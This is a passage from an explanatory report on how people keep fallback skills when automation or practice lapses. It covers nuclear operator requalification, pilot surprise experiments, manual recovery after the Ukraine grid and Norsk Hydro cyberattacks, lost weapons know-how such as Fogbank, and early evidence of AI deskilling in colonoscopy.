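From 1987 the NRC required every operator to pass its own exam once during each six-year licence. The share of operators who passed rose from 83 to 91 per cent by fiscal year 1991, according to the NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994). The share of plants with satisfactory programs rose from 81 to 90 per cent. Examiners found 10 unsatisfactory programs in their first 79 evaluations, and 6 in the next 120.

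Better training may explain much of this improvement, but the NRC revised the exam in 1988, and plants had time to learn what examiners wanted. One commenter from the industry also told the NRC that plants commonly rearranged their crews for the exam, grouping people whose six-year licence terms were nearly up. Examiners therefore sometimes tested crews that did not normally work together.

Operators found the exams very stressful. One shift supervisor called the week of exams "worse than the year I spent in Vietnam", and managers feared that experienced people would leave. In a 1991 trial, NRC examiners and the plants' assessors graded the same crews independently and reached the same conclusions. In 1994 the NRC stopped giving the exams routinely and began inspecting the plants' own programs instead.

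Vermont and Illinois objected. Vermont said the NRC had discovered an unsatisfactory program at the Vermont Yankee plant only by giving its own exams. Illinois doubted that plants would maintain the quality of their training without periodic independent tests. The NRC replied that its new inspections would also have exposed the problems at Vermont Yankee. The trial supports the NRC to some extent, but the assessors knew that the regulator was grading alongside them, so the trial is weaker evidence of how strictly they grade alone.

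#### Real events

It is much harder to show that retraining improves how operators handle real events. After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed crew sizes, exams, simulators and experience requirements, so nobody can credit retraining alone with any later improvement. Serious accidents are also too rare to compare trained crews with untrained ones, and regulators could hardly leave some crews untrained for an experiment.

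In the late 1980s, INPO's president, Zack Pate, said the industry was seeing "troublesome events that cannot be traced to inadequate training". He blamed a lack of professionalism. His account suggests training had become a smaller part of the problem, but he was not a neutral judge, because INPO accredited the training.

The clearest example of what Pate meant is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. On 31 March 1987, days after publishing its new licensing rule, the NRC ordered a reactor there to shut down because operators and shift supervisors routinely slept on duty. Investigators found that for at least five months staff had also read magazines, played video games and held rubber-band fights. The operators were licensed, and the NRC blamed poor management and a lack of professionalism rather than gaps in its requirements. The immediate problem was inattention, whereas an exam measures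 what people can do when they know someone is watching.

Researchers may be able to get better evidence from inspection records, since inspectors already examine how plants change their training after operators make significant mistakes at work. Researchers could combine these records across plants and check whether crews with higher simulator scores make fewer or less serious errors during real reactor trips and equipment failures. One weakness of such a study is that few crews with very low scores would be working in the control room, because plants retrain operators who fail.

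### Accidents in which operators have little to do

Many plants need very little from operators at the start of an accident, so a good safety record would not prove that operators are skilled. Designers commonly assume that operators will take no essential action for the first 10 to 30 minutes. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which uses gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, can go about three days without operator action in the accidents it is designed for.

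Nuclear plants follow Bainbridge's advice that rapid failures need a reliable automatic response, which also gives operators time to work out what has happened. Operators still have to confirm that the automatic systems have started, find the right procedure and notice if the accident does not fit it. Diagnosis and restraint, which the crew at Three Mile Island lacked, therefore matter more in the first minutes than quick manual control.

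### Digital control rooms

Older control rooms have walls of switches and dials. Newer ones rely heavily on "soft" controls, which operators select on a screen. Minsk, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Technical Basis for Physical Fidelity of NRC Control Room Training Simulators*, reviewed advanced designs to decide how the NRC should train its own staff. They found that the screens were very different from older equipment, but that operators controlled mostly the same systems and watched mostly the same measurements.

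An operator moving to a digital control room therefore has to learn new ways to find information and work the controls, but most of their knowledge of how a reactor behaves still applies. Digital controls also make operators harder to supervise. On an old panel, anyone nearby can see which switch a colleague is reaching for. Minsk and colleagues warned that inspectors would find it harder to see from a distance what an operator was reading or adjusting on a screen, and senior operators may have the same difficulty.

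The review also suggests that a simulator does not have to look exactly like the control room to teach understanding. Minsk and colleagues surveyed 97 NRC inspectors and examiners. Most said that the agency's simulators differed from the control rooms where they worked, but that this had little effect on their performance. Operators probably need a closer match, because they have to find and use the right control themselves, while inspectors only have to judge other people's actions.

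### New reactor designs

In 2026 the NRC introduced Part 53, a new set of rules that developers of advanced reactors can choose to follow. It took effect on 29 April, according to the American Nuclear Society. Existing plants still operate under the older rules, Part 55.

Part 53 divides plants into "interaction-dependent" and "self-reliant" classes, according to eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*. A self-reliant plant must meet its safety criteria without anyone taking action. According to eCFR, its safety features must also withstand credible human errors, including people taking actions they should not. That would rule out a design in which operators could cause an accident like Three Mile Island by turning down the emergency cooling.

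| | Existing plants (Part 55) | Interaction-dependent plants (Part 53) | Self-reliant plants (Part 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The NRC licenses each operator | The NRC licenses each operator | A general licence covers anyone employed in the role |
| Tests | Operating test every year and written exam every two years | Complete exam at least every two years | Complete exam at an interval that the plant proposes |
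| What operators practise | The list of 27 items, or an approved alternative | Whatever the plant's approved program identifies | The same, but it must include working the controls of the plant or a simulator |
| Time on shift | Fixed minimum each quarter | The plant's approved proficiency program | The plant's own proficiency program |

Part 53 gives plants more freedom over how they keep operators in practice, but they must still do so. Even at a self-reliant plant, operators must be able to shut down the reactor, interpret its data and evaluate an emergency. The NRC must approve the training and exams, and anyone who fails a requalification exam cannot work as an operator until they complete any necessary retraining and pass a retake, according to eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*. Part 53 is stricter here than the older rule,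 which only allows the NRC to require more training.

The flexibility makes sense because advanced reactors vary widely, and a list written for today's plants would fit some of them badly. But it also means that more depends on the NRC's judgement when it approves each program. An inspector can easily check whether an operator has practised enough when the rule sets a minimum number of shifts. If each plant sets its own standard, inspectors also have to judge whether that standard is adequate, with little evidence from real events to guide them.

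The NRC has proposed going further for very small reactors. Its draft *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, published in May 2026, would permit remote and autonomous operation. It could also allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet, Power Magazine reports. Such an operator might see more startups and faults than someone at a single large plant, and so get more practice. But if several reactors needed attention at once, the operator would have less time to understand what was happening at each.

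## Do drills prepare people for a real failure?

Most nuclear operators pass their simulator tests, but they know when they are taking one. Experiments with airline pilots suggest that this matters a lot, because pilots who handle a fault well when they expect it often handle it badly when they don't. Less predictable practice helps, at least within a single training session.

When hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015, staff restored it by hand within hours. This shows that some of them still had the skill, but not that drills had preserved it.

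### The same emergency, with and without warning

The year before he published his study of hand-flying, Steve Casner reported an experiment he had run with two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them emergencies as pilots practise them in training. All 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

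The emergencies were a stall, an engine failure on take-off and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), according to Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. Pilots are supposed to know how to handle all three. Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills leave out the first step, recognising the emergency. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises the response but not working out what has happened.

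Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) ran a more tightly controlled test in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls and other upsets in a simulator, then faced the same stall twice, once with warning and once without. Before the unannounced stall, the pilots thought they had moved on to an experiment about sensory illusions. A researcher asked them to rate how sick they felt, using a scale beside the throttle, and while they were looking away a simulated tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots. Half the pilots had the unannounced stall first.

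| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle before moving the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose before doing anything else with the controls | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded promptly to the stall warning and avoided setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
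| Used the trim, which helps to hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots completed fewer recovery steps when the stall surprised them, and none completed more. They also took 4.1 seconds to react instead of 2.0, although the distraction probably caused part of the delay. Skill decay cannot explain the difference, because the pilots had practised the recovery in the same session.

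The scoring was so strict that a pilot who lowered the nose at once but also rolled hard to level the wings failed the second step. All 20 pilots recovered without losing a dangerous amount of height. Many also missed steps when they expected the stall, so the short practice session had not made them proficient, and Landman and colleagues accept that fully proficient pilots might cope better with surprise. On the other hand, the pilots were not significantly more anxious during the unexpected stall. A real emergency would probably frighten them, which could worsen their performance.

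### Practising with less warning

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a different kind of practice would help. They split 20 airline pilots into two equal groups and had them fly an unfamiliar light aircraft in a simulator. Both groups practised engine and rudder failures in 14 short runs over about half an hour.

The researchers told one group what would fail and how to respond, then had them repeat the same exercise several times before moving on to the next. They told the other group only that something would go wrong, mixed the types of failure, and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected.

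The final test combined the two failures. One engine lost most of its power, the rudder later became much less effective, and the pilots had to work out for themselves how to land. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Inside Science reports that the pilots with unpredictable practice were better at revising their idea of what was happening.

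This is a large difference for half an hour of practice, but it was limited to what the pilots had practised. In a separate test, the researchers made the airspeed reading drift from the true speed, and the two groups did about equally well. The unpredictable practice seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, well enough to apply it in a new situation. It did not make them better at handling surprises in general, which is what Bainbridge hoped training in general strategies could do. The tests took place straight after the practice, so they don't show whether the benefit would last until a pilot's next simulator session months later.

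During practice, the unpredictable group took longer to identify the failures. An airline that judged training by how smoothly sessions went might therefore choose the less effective kind.

Airlines also find it hard to keep their tests secret. In NASA's *Training for Emergencies*, one pilot says that each class of new pilots at his airline gives the next class a book listing the examiners and what each of them asks. Inside Science reports that pilots can often guess what is coming from the pattern of a simulator session. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* included extra scenarios with rare or puzzling faults because the researchers expected trouble surprising enough pilots.

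### What should a refresher consist of?

People also need to remember the skill between drills. Frank and Kluge (2018) compared several ways of refreshing a skill in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* They gave 240 engineering students two hours of training in starting up a simulated waste-water plant, which meant setting valves and heaters in the right order at the right time. A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about 30 minutes, and a week after that, all the students tried to start the plant without help.

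There were three kinds of refresher:

- **Practice:** students started the plant four times and could use the manual.
- **Skill test:** students had one chance to start the plant, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
- **Rehearsal:** students did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding mistakes in a procedure, but did not operate the plant.

Frank and Kluge ran the experiment three times, with a different version of the task and 80 new students each time. The table shows students' mistakes in the final test as a percentage of all possible mistakes.

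| Version of the task | Practice | Skill test | Rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps always in the same order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Later steps depend on the plant's temperature | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two procedures at the same time | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

In the three experiments combined, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than a skill test. But students in the practice group started the plant four times and those in the skill test group only once, so the amount of practice may matter more than the type.

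In the table, rehearsal looks almost as good as a skill test, but students who had rehearsed produced far less purified gas in the version where later steps depended on temperature. They averaged less than one litre, compared with 160 litres for those who had taken a skill test and 106 for those who had practised. Earlier work by the same researchers had also found that people keep a skill better if they are tested on carrying out the procedure than if they only answer questions about it. If an organisation refreshes a fallback skill with an online quiz, its staff may therefore be able to describe the procedure but not carry it out successfully.

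Frank and Kluge suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time than practice, although both took about half an hour in their experiment. An employer can also use a skill test to find out who can no longer do the task.

The students forgot quickly. In the simplest version, those who had no refresher went from making 11 per cent of the possible mistakes to making 53 per cent two weeks later. These figures exaggerate the loss, because the researchers compared each student's best attempt after training with the first attempt two weeks later.

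Experienced operators would probably forget less than students who had trained for two hours. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a wider research review, reports that people with more experience and motivation are more likely to retain complex skills, and that even minor refreshers help. Frank and Kluge's results cover only two weeks, so they cannot show how often a professional needs a refresher.

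### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. They took remote control of the companies' software and used it to open circuit breakers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government's account, which attributes the attack to the Russian state.

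The hackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to substations, and interfered with backup power supplies. At one company they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

*Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, reports that the companies' staff switched to manual operation and restored the substations on site. One distributor, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours. The outages as a whole lasted several hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training organisation.

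All three companies restored power to their customers, but two months later they were still running under what CISA called "constrained operations" and had not regained normal control of their networks. CISA does not estimate how much of their usual capability they had.

CISA also does not say who operated the breakers or whether the companies had rehearsed doing so. E-ISAC and SANS suggest that the three networks were attractive targets because they were automated enough for an attacker to open breakers at many substations remotely. But field crews may still have worked at the substations during maintenance and repairs. If so, their ordinary work had kept them skilled at operating the breakers, and the companies were lucky that automation had not yet replaced that work.

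The task was also more forgiving than flying an aircraft. A crew must check that it is safe to close a breaker, but the breaker then normally stays closed while the crew moves on to the next one. The recovery is good evidence that people can restore a service in stages after losing their automation, but weaker evidence about jobs that need continuous control or a correct diagnosis within seconds.

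### Aluminium production at Norsk Hydro

In March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company refused to pay the ransom, disconnected its plants from the network and ran many of them manually.

The company's smelters kept working almost normally. The division that shapes aluminium into products such as window frames and car parts suffered more damage. The company reported that this division was producing about half its normal output within days and 70 to 80 per cent after a week, although its building systems unit had almost stopped. The company estimated that the first week cost it more than 300 million Norwegian kroner.

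Some retired employees reportedly came back to help their former colleagues work without computers. This suggests some of the skill had survived by luck. A plant cannot count on its retired staff being healthy, nearby and willing, and in another ten years fewer of them will remember the old methods.

Output also depends on more than operators' skill. Workers may know how to run a plant's machines but not which products customers have ordered. The percentages therefore measure how well the company coped, and only indirectly how well its workers could do the job by hand.

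### What makes a drill informative

These experiments and recoveries suggest how to design a drill that reveals whether people could cope with a real failure.

People should not know when the fault will come during a drill. Managers can tell staff to expect a drill in the next month without giving the day. They can also run some sessions without a fault, to find out how often people see faults that are not there.

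Operators in a drill should also not be told what has failed. The crew of the USS *Essex* knew that they had no GPS. CISA says contingency plans should assume that the control system is actively working against safe operation. A drill based on that assumption would be harder, because operators would have to decide which readings to trust before they did anything else.

Faults should also vary from one drill to the next. In a review for the FAA, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that aircraft can now fail in too many ways for checklists to cover them all. E-ISAC and SANS give similar advice to electricity companies, because attackers learn from earlier attacks and change their methods.

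A drill needs to last long enough to expose the problems of a real failure. Landman's pilots recovered from their stall in a little over 20 seconds. That is realistic for a stall, but the Ukrainian companies had to work without normal controls for at least two months. An afternoon's exercise could show whether a crew can close a breaker, but not whether the company has enough trained people to cover every shift or how many mistakes they make when tired.

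The organisers also need a record of the right answer that does not depend on the participants. Landman's team used a computer program to score the pilots from recordings of their control movements, and on the *Essex* a separate team tracked the ship by GPS. Without such a record, a crew may believe it did well because nothing obviously went wrong.

Finally, a drill on real equipment needs a limit at which somebody steps in, as the *Essex* exercise had. Organisers should choose the limit beforehand, because people watching a drill go badly may be tempted to give the crew longer. They should count each intervention as a failure to complete the task, even if the crew might have recovered.

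These features can conflict. Deliberately causing an unannounced failure on a passenger aircraft or in a working power station would be reckless, so the most surprising drills belong in simulators. Exercises on real equipment can last longer and involve more of the organisation, but people usually need some warning. An organisation could run short surprise drills to test whether people recognise a failure, and longer, announced ones to test whether it can keep working.

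### Failures and successes that nobody reports

The real events that get reported are a biased sample, because companies have good reason to publicise an impressive recovery and may say as little as they can about a poor one. The Navy publicised the *Essex* crossing, but it would have had less reason to publicise a crossing in which the ship gave up and switched its GPS back on. Readers who hear mainly about successes will overestimate how many organisations could manage without automation.

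Accident research has the opposite bias. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* describes a study of 69 take-offs that crews abandoned at high speed. In more than half, the crew had misunderstood the problem. But the investigators were studying aircraft that ran off the end of the runway, so they would have left out crews who diagnosed the problem correctly and stopped in time. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often pilots in general misread a fault.

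Few of these events have a comparison group. Nobody knows how long the Ukrainian outages would have lasted if field crews had never operated a breaker by hand, or whether regular drills would have shortened them. The three companies are too few for a useful comparison, and they differed in equipment and damage as well as in their staff's skills.

Even the experimental evidence is limited. Hancock and colleagues concluded that they could not do a formal meta-analysis of the research on unexpected events in aviation. Airlines could gather better evidence fairly cheaply, because their pilots already train in simulators regularly. An airline could choose at random which pilots get unpredictable practice, then give everyone the same unannounced fault at their next session several months later. It would need to publish the results even if the unpredictable practice made no difference.

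## Can design and research skills be preserved in the same way?

Examiners can score a pilot's stall recovery because experts agree on the correct steps. There are no agreed steps for inventing something or judging whether an untried design will work, so an organisation may struggle to tell whether its staff still have these skills. They are also cognitive skills, which tend to fade sooner than control skills.

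The best-documented case is the design of American nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and switched from designing new warheads to refurbishing old ones. The designers' skills went unused because of the halt in testing, not because of automation, although computer simulation later replaced part of the testing. The W93 warhead, which is still in development, would be the first new design to enter service since 1989, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

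### Know-how that is hard to write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons design relies on tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Their example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but nobody learns from a textbook. The article is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

Tacit knowledge can disappear when the last people who have it retire without training successors, whereas written knowledge is hard to lose once there are enough copies. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that a break of about two generations might be enough to lose the tacit knowledge used in weapons design. People could still design weapons after that, but they would have to rediscover much of this knowledge, perhaps as slowly as the first time. They might not know whether they had recovered the old skill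 or developed a different one.

Part of their evidence comes from the Second World War. In a summary for The Independent, they recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. This shows that knowing the theory was not enough, but not how much of the missing knowledge was tacit, since engineers could have written down some of what they discovered.

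The interviews are more direct evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. By the 1980s designers relied heavily on computer simulations, but these left out some of the physics and approximated the rest. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the test result. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers therefore needed judgement to decide which results to trust.

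One designer had tried and failed to put this judgement into a classified textbook because it was "too dynamic." Newcomers learned it by working with experienced colleagues, who questioned their results. Even a newcomer who knew the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Few people got that far. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, and another counted about seventy.

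Designers also used their judgement on routine problems. When factory staff found a nick or scratch on a component, they could ask the designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon. Factory staff had know-how of their own, because they had to fill the gaps that written specifications always left.

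MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how other countries developed nuclear weapons. The Soviet and British programs both began by trying to reproduce an American design, and the Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of it. Even so, both had to reinvent much of the work. But these countries were also building a new industry, so it is hard to say how much of their effort went into recovering know-how.

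### How strong is the argument?

Many of the designers wanted to keep testing weapons, so they had a reason to stress their own judgement and to claim that only tests could maintain their skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that readers should take this testimony with "a pinch of salt". Nobody checked how good the designers' judgement was, and Childs's study of private pilots showed that people can badly misjudge their own performance on particular tasks.

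The interviewees had also spent their careers on sophisticated designs with little margin for error, where judgement matters most. Simpler designs are more forgiving, so the argument may apply mainly to the most demanding work in a field.

The success of several other countries is harder to explain away, because they acquired the skill with little personal contact with earlier programs. Capable people can evidently develop it without experienced teachers. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that these countries succeeded by reinventing the skill. They also acknowledge that anyone who starts again has advantages the first team lacked, such as knowing the task is possible and bringing know-how from related fields.

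Both sides can therefore agree that people could rebuild a lost design skill, but they disagree about how long it would take and how much it would cost. Losing the skill may be tolerable for an organisation that can wait ten years.

### Fogbank

The American government has had to restart a lost manufacturing process, and auditors recorded the cost. The process made Fogbank, the code name for a secret material used in some American warheads. The government produced Fogbank in the 1980s, closed the production plant in the 1990s and later dismantled all but a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, found that it needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

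*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, reports that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank and that almost all the staff who knew how had left. NNSA recognised this as one of the greatest risks to the program and made a sensible plan to build the new plant early enough for two years of trial production, practise at the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case Fogbank failed.

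It did not carry out any part of the plan properly:

- The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for trial production. It was the first new manufacturing plant at the site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and prepare the equipment.
- NNSA moved the pilot plant's funding to other programs in 2003. It paid for more work from 2004, which showed that certain techniques greatly affected quality, but it did less than it had planned.
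- NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. Yet after an earlier refurbishment program, its own review had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort did not fix them in time, so the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready, which included maintaining its technicians' skills while they waited.

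#### The missing ingredient

Los Alamos explained the technical problem in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, which TWZ summarises. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their new version produced a purer material than the old one. But the old material had worked partly because of an impurity, so NNSA had to change the process to put the impurity back.

The original staff had never documented or controlled the impurity, so they probably did not know that it mattered. Fogbank is therefore an odd example of lost tacit knowledge, because the new team could not have learned about the impurity from a retired expert or a complete set of the old instructions. The old plant had made good material because its staff kept repeating the same process, including a part they did not understand. The new team now understands the process better than the original staff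 did.

#### Lost knowledge or bad management?

NNSA denied GAO's finding that it had lost the knowledge. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had not forgotten the recipe and that the difficulties were normal for a complex new process. It conceded that retirements had "further complicated the task". NNSA may well have had the recipe, but following it did not produce usable material.

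The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argued that poor planning and management contributed at least as much to the trouble as the loss of trained staff. GAO's findings partly support this, since the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the first warhead. Missing knowledge created the problem, but bad management used up the time NNSA had set aside to solve it. With another year of trials, staff might have found the impurity in time.

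Some people also cited Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads and build new facilities. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* concluded instead that existing programs could recover a lost process if it got enough attention. One material is weak evidence for either position. NNSA did recover the process, but it took about eight years from the decision to restart.

### Learning without tests

Fogbank was a manufacturing problem, and staff could tell they had failed because the material they made was unusable. Weapons designers lost that kind of feedback when testing ended in 1992. Until then, tests showed designers how far off their predictions were. Their colleagues were demanding too, and one designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test.

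Tests were an imperfect check even then. They mostly measured the overall result of an explosion, so a wrong theory could give the right total. They were also too expensive for designers to test every possibility. But they could show that an entire group of experts was wrong, which the experts could not easily discover on their own.

After testing stopped, the laboratories got some of the world's most powerful computers and new facilities for smaller experiments. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that these helped them understand the physics better and train a new generation. In this respect, the replacement for testing added to knowledge as well as preserving it. But the article also reports that, according to senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos, confidence in the weapons still rests on expert judgement.

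A simulation is a poor test of that judgement if the same people choose its approximations and decide whether to believe the result. Physical experiments still catch mistakes. When NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb, it assumed that it could design one component by computer analysis alone and that a physical test would then succeed, but GAO found that some tests failed. Reviewers from Livermore and the Air Force recommended a delay and more tests, but NNSA went ahead with production to stay on schedule.

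The same program shows why customers need expertise as well. The Air Force officer overseeing it lacked the necessary technical and managerial background. As a result, the Air Force did not object to missing tests until most of the testing was over.

### Practice projects

Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016. The law requires the weapons laboratories and factories to keep practising every stage of the work, from concept through design and certification to production. It also calls for experienced designers and engineers to pass on their knowledge and direct experience to the next generation, and for periodic demonstrations, such as building prototypes. The law treats design as a skill that needs practice even when the military has not ordered a new weapon.

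In 2026 NNSA proposed a "rapid and advanced capabilities" program with overlapping aims. It would combine work from two older programs and cover the design, prototyping and demonstration of advanced systems (Liang 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*). NNSA asked for $499 million for fiscal year 2027, compared with the $305 million Congress gave the offices involved the year before. The request is less than 2 per cent of the $27.4 billion the agency sought for weapons work. Because the program is also meant to deliver weapons faster, its budget does not show how much the country spends on practice.

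#### Does practice work if nobody uses the result?

A project can teach designers a lot even if the product never enters service. They have to choose between alternatives, defend their choices and work with engineers who may find those choices impractical. A younger designer can lead a practice project when managers would give a real one to someone more experienced. If the team builds a prototype, they also find out whether some of their predictions were right.

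What people learn from a project depends on how far it goes. A paper study doesn't expose manufacturing problems, and the people who worked on it may never find out that they were wrong. Even building a prototype may not reveal problems that arise in full production. Work at NNSA's pilot plant revealed some of the techniques that affected Fogbank's quality, but the agency still found problems in the final batches. More time at the pilot plant might have exposed those problems, so the case is only modest evidence against small-scale practice.

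Stakes may matter too. A designer who knows that nobody will use the product can leave an awkward problem unsolved, but a team with a fixed delivery date may hide doubts or skip tests, as NNSA did with the B61. A practice project gives people more freedom to fail, as long as somebody examines the failure afterwards.

Cancelled projects could help show how much designers learn from the final stages of development. NNSA spent about $480 million on refurbishing the W80 warhead before cancelling the work in 2007. Its staff did several years of real engineering on a product they never delivered, although nobody had planned this as practice. If they later performed as well as colleagues whose projects reached production, that would suggest the final stages add little to a designer's judgement. A fair comparison would need to allow for differences in experience and in the difficulty of the later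 work.

Today's designers also have plenty of real work. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists seven warhead modernisation programs running at the same time. If designers' work improves over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether practice projects or these programs caused the improvement.

#### How could anyone tell?

A laboratory could test designers' judgement by asking them to write down their predictions before an experiment, along with how confident they are, and comparing the predictions with the results over several years. This would be a more direct test than counting completed projects, which shows only that people were busy. Good designers should make smaller errors and know when they are likely to be wrong.

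Old test results could serve the same purpose if the laboratories chose ones that younger designers had not seen. The designers would have to commit to an answer before running a simulation. The laboratories adopt a new program only after it reproduces earlier results, so a designer who ran the program first might get the right answer without showing judgement.

Managers could also adapt Gan and Gan's planted-error test by giving reviewers a mix of sound and flawed designs. None of these exercises would measure originality. To measure it, a laboratory could give several teams the same open problem, build the most promising solutions and see which ones work. It would need many such contests to separate skill from luck.

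Senior designers' opinions are a weaker measure, because these designers taught the people they are grading and may share their mistakes. Their opinions will also become less valuable, because soon almost nobody at the laboratories will have seen a full test of their own design. A designer who was 35 when testing stopped turned 69 in 2026.

### What to write down and what to practise

Good records can be useful for decades. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of most American warheads between 1952 and 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of the plant's laboratory notebooks, data, procedures and drawings in a vault in Denver. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says these records help its staff make better-informed decisions today.

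That is the laboratory's own judgement, and its expert staff know how to interpret what they find. Even with the records, the government still has to pay to restore production. NNSA asked for $4.9 billion for this work in fiscal year 2027, according to Liang. Much of the expense is for facilities and equipment, which no archive could replace.

Records are best at preserving measurements, procedures and the results of past experiments, including failures. They can also preserve the reasons for a decision if people write them down at the time. The Fogbank case suggests keeping samples of materials too, because later staff can measure properties that nobody originally thought to record. A laboratory can test its records cheaply by asking a team that has never done the work to reproduce an old result from the records alone.

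If the team fails, it will find gaps while some of the original staff can still fill them. But some gaps will be in things the original staff never knew. To find those, an organisation has to keep the process running at a small scale, or restart it early enough to fail several times before it needs the product. In some cases, replacing the process may be better. NNSA plans to do this with several old methods, some of which it has not used for more than 30 years.

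Judgement is harder to store. A new designer can learn from a record that an experienced one ignored a scratch or distrusted a simulation, and even why, but reading the record does not give them practice at making that decision in a case nobody has seen before. That practice requires live projects, where an experienced colleague can question the decision and the result could show that both of them were wrong.

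The projects also have to begin while there are still experienced people to learn from. The designers estimate that full training takes about ten years, so a laboratory that waits for its experts to announce their retirement will probably start too late.

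## Is AI already eroding expert and research skill?

Weapons designers lost much of their practice when their government stopped testing. Doctors, programmers and AI researchers still do their work every day, but AI now does part of it. This could erode experts' skills and keep newcomers from learning them, but people may also stop using a skill because the work has changed and they no longer need it. These three effects are easy to confuse because in each case people do worse without the AI.

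So far there is good evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new, at least in the short term. The evidence on whether it makes experts worse is conflicting.

### Doctors who look for polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyse the camera's video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

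*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

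The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed.

Several things did change, or may have:

- **The patients:** The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination.
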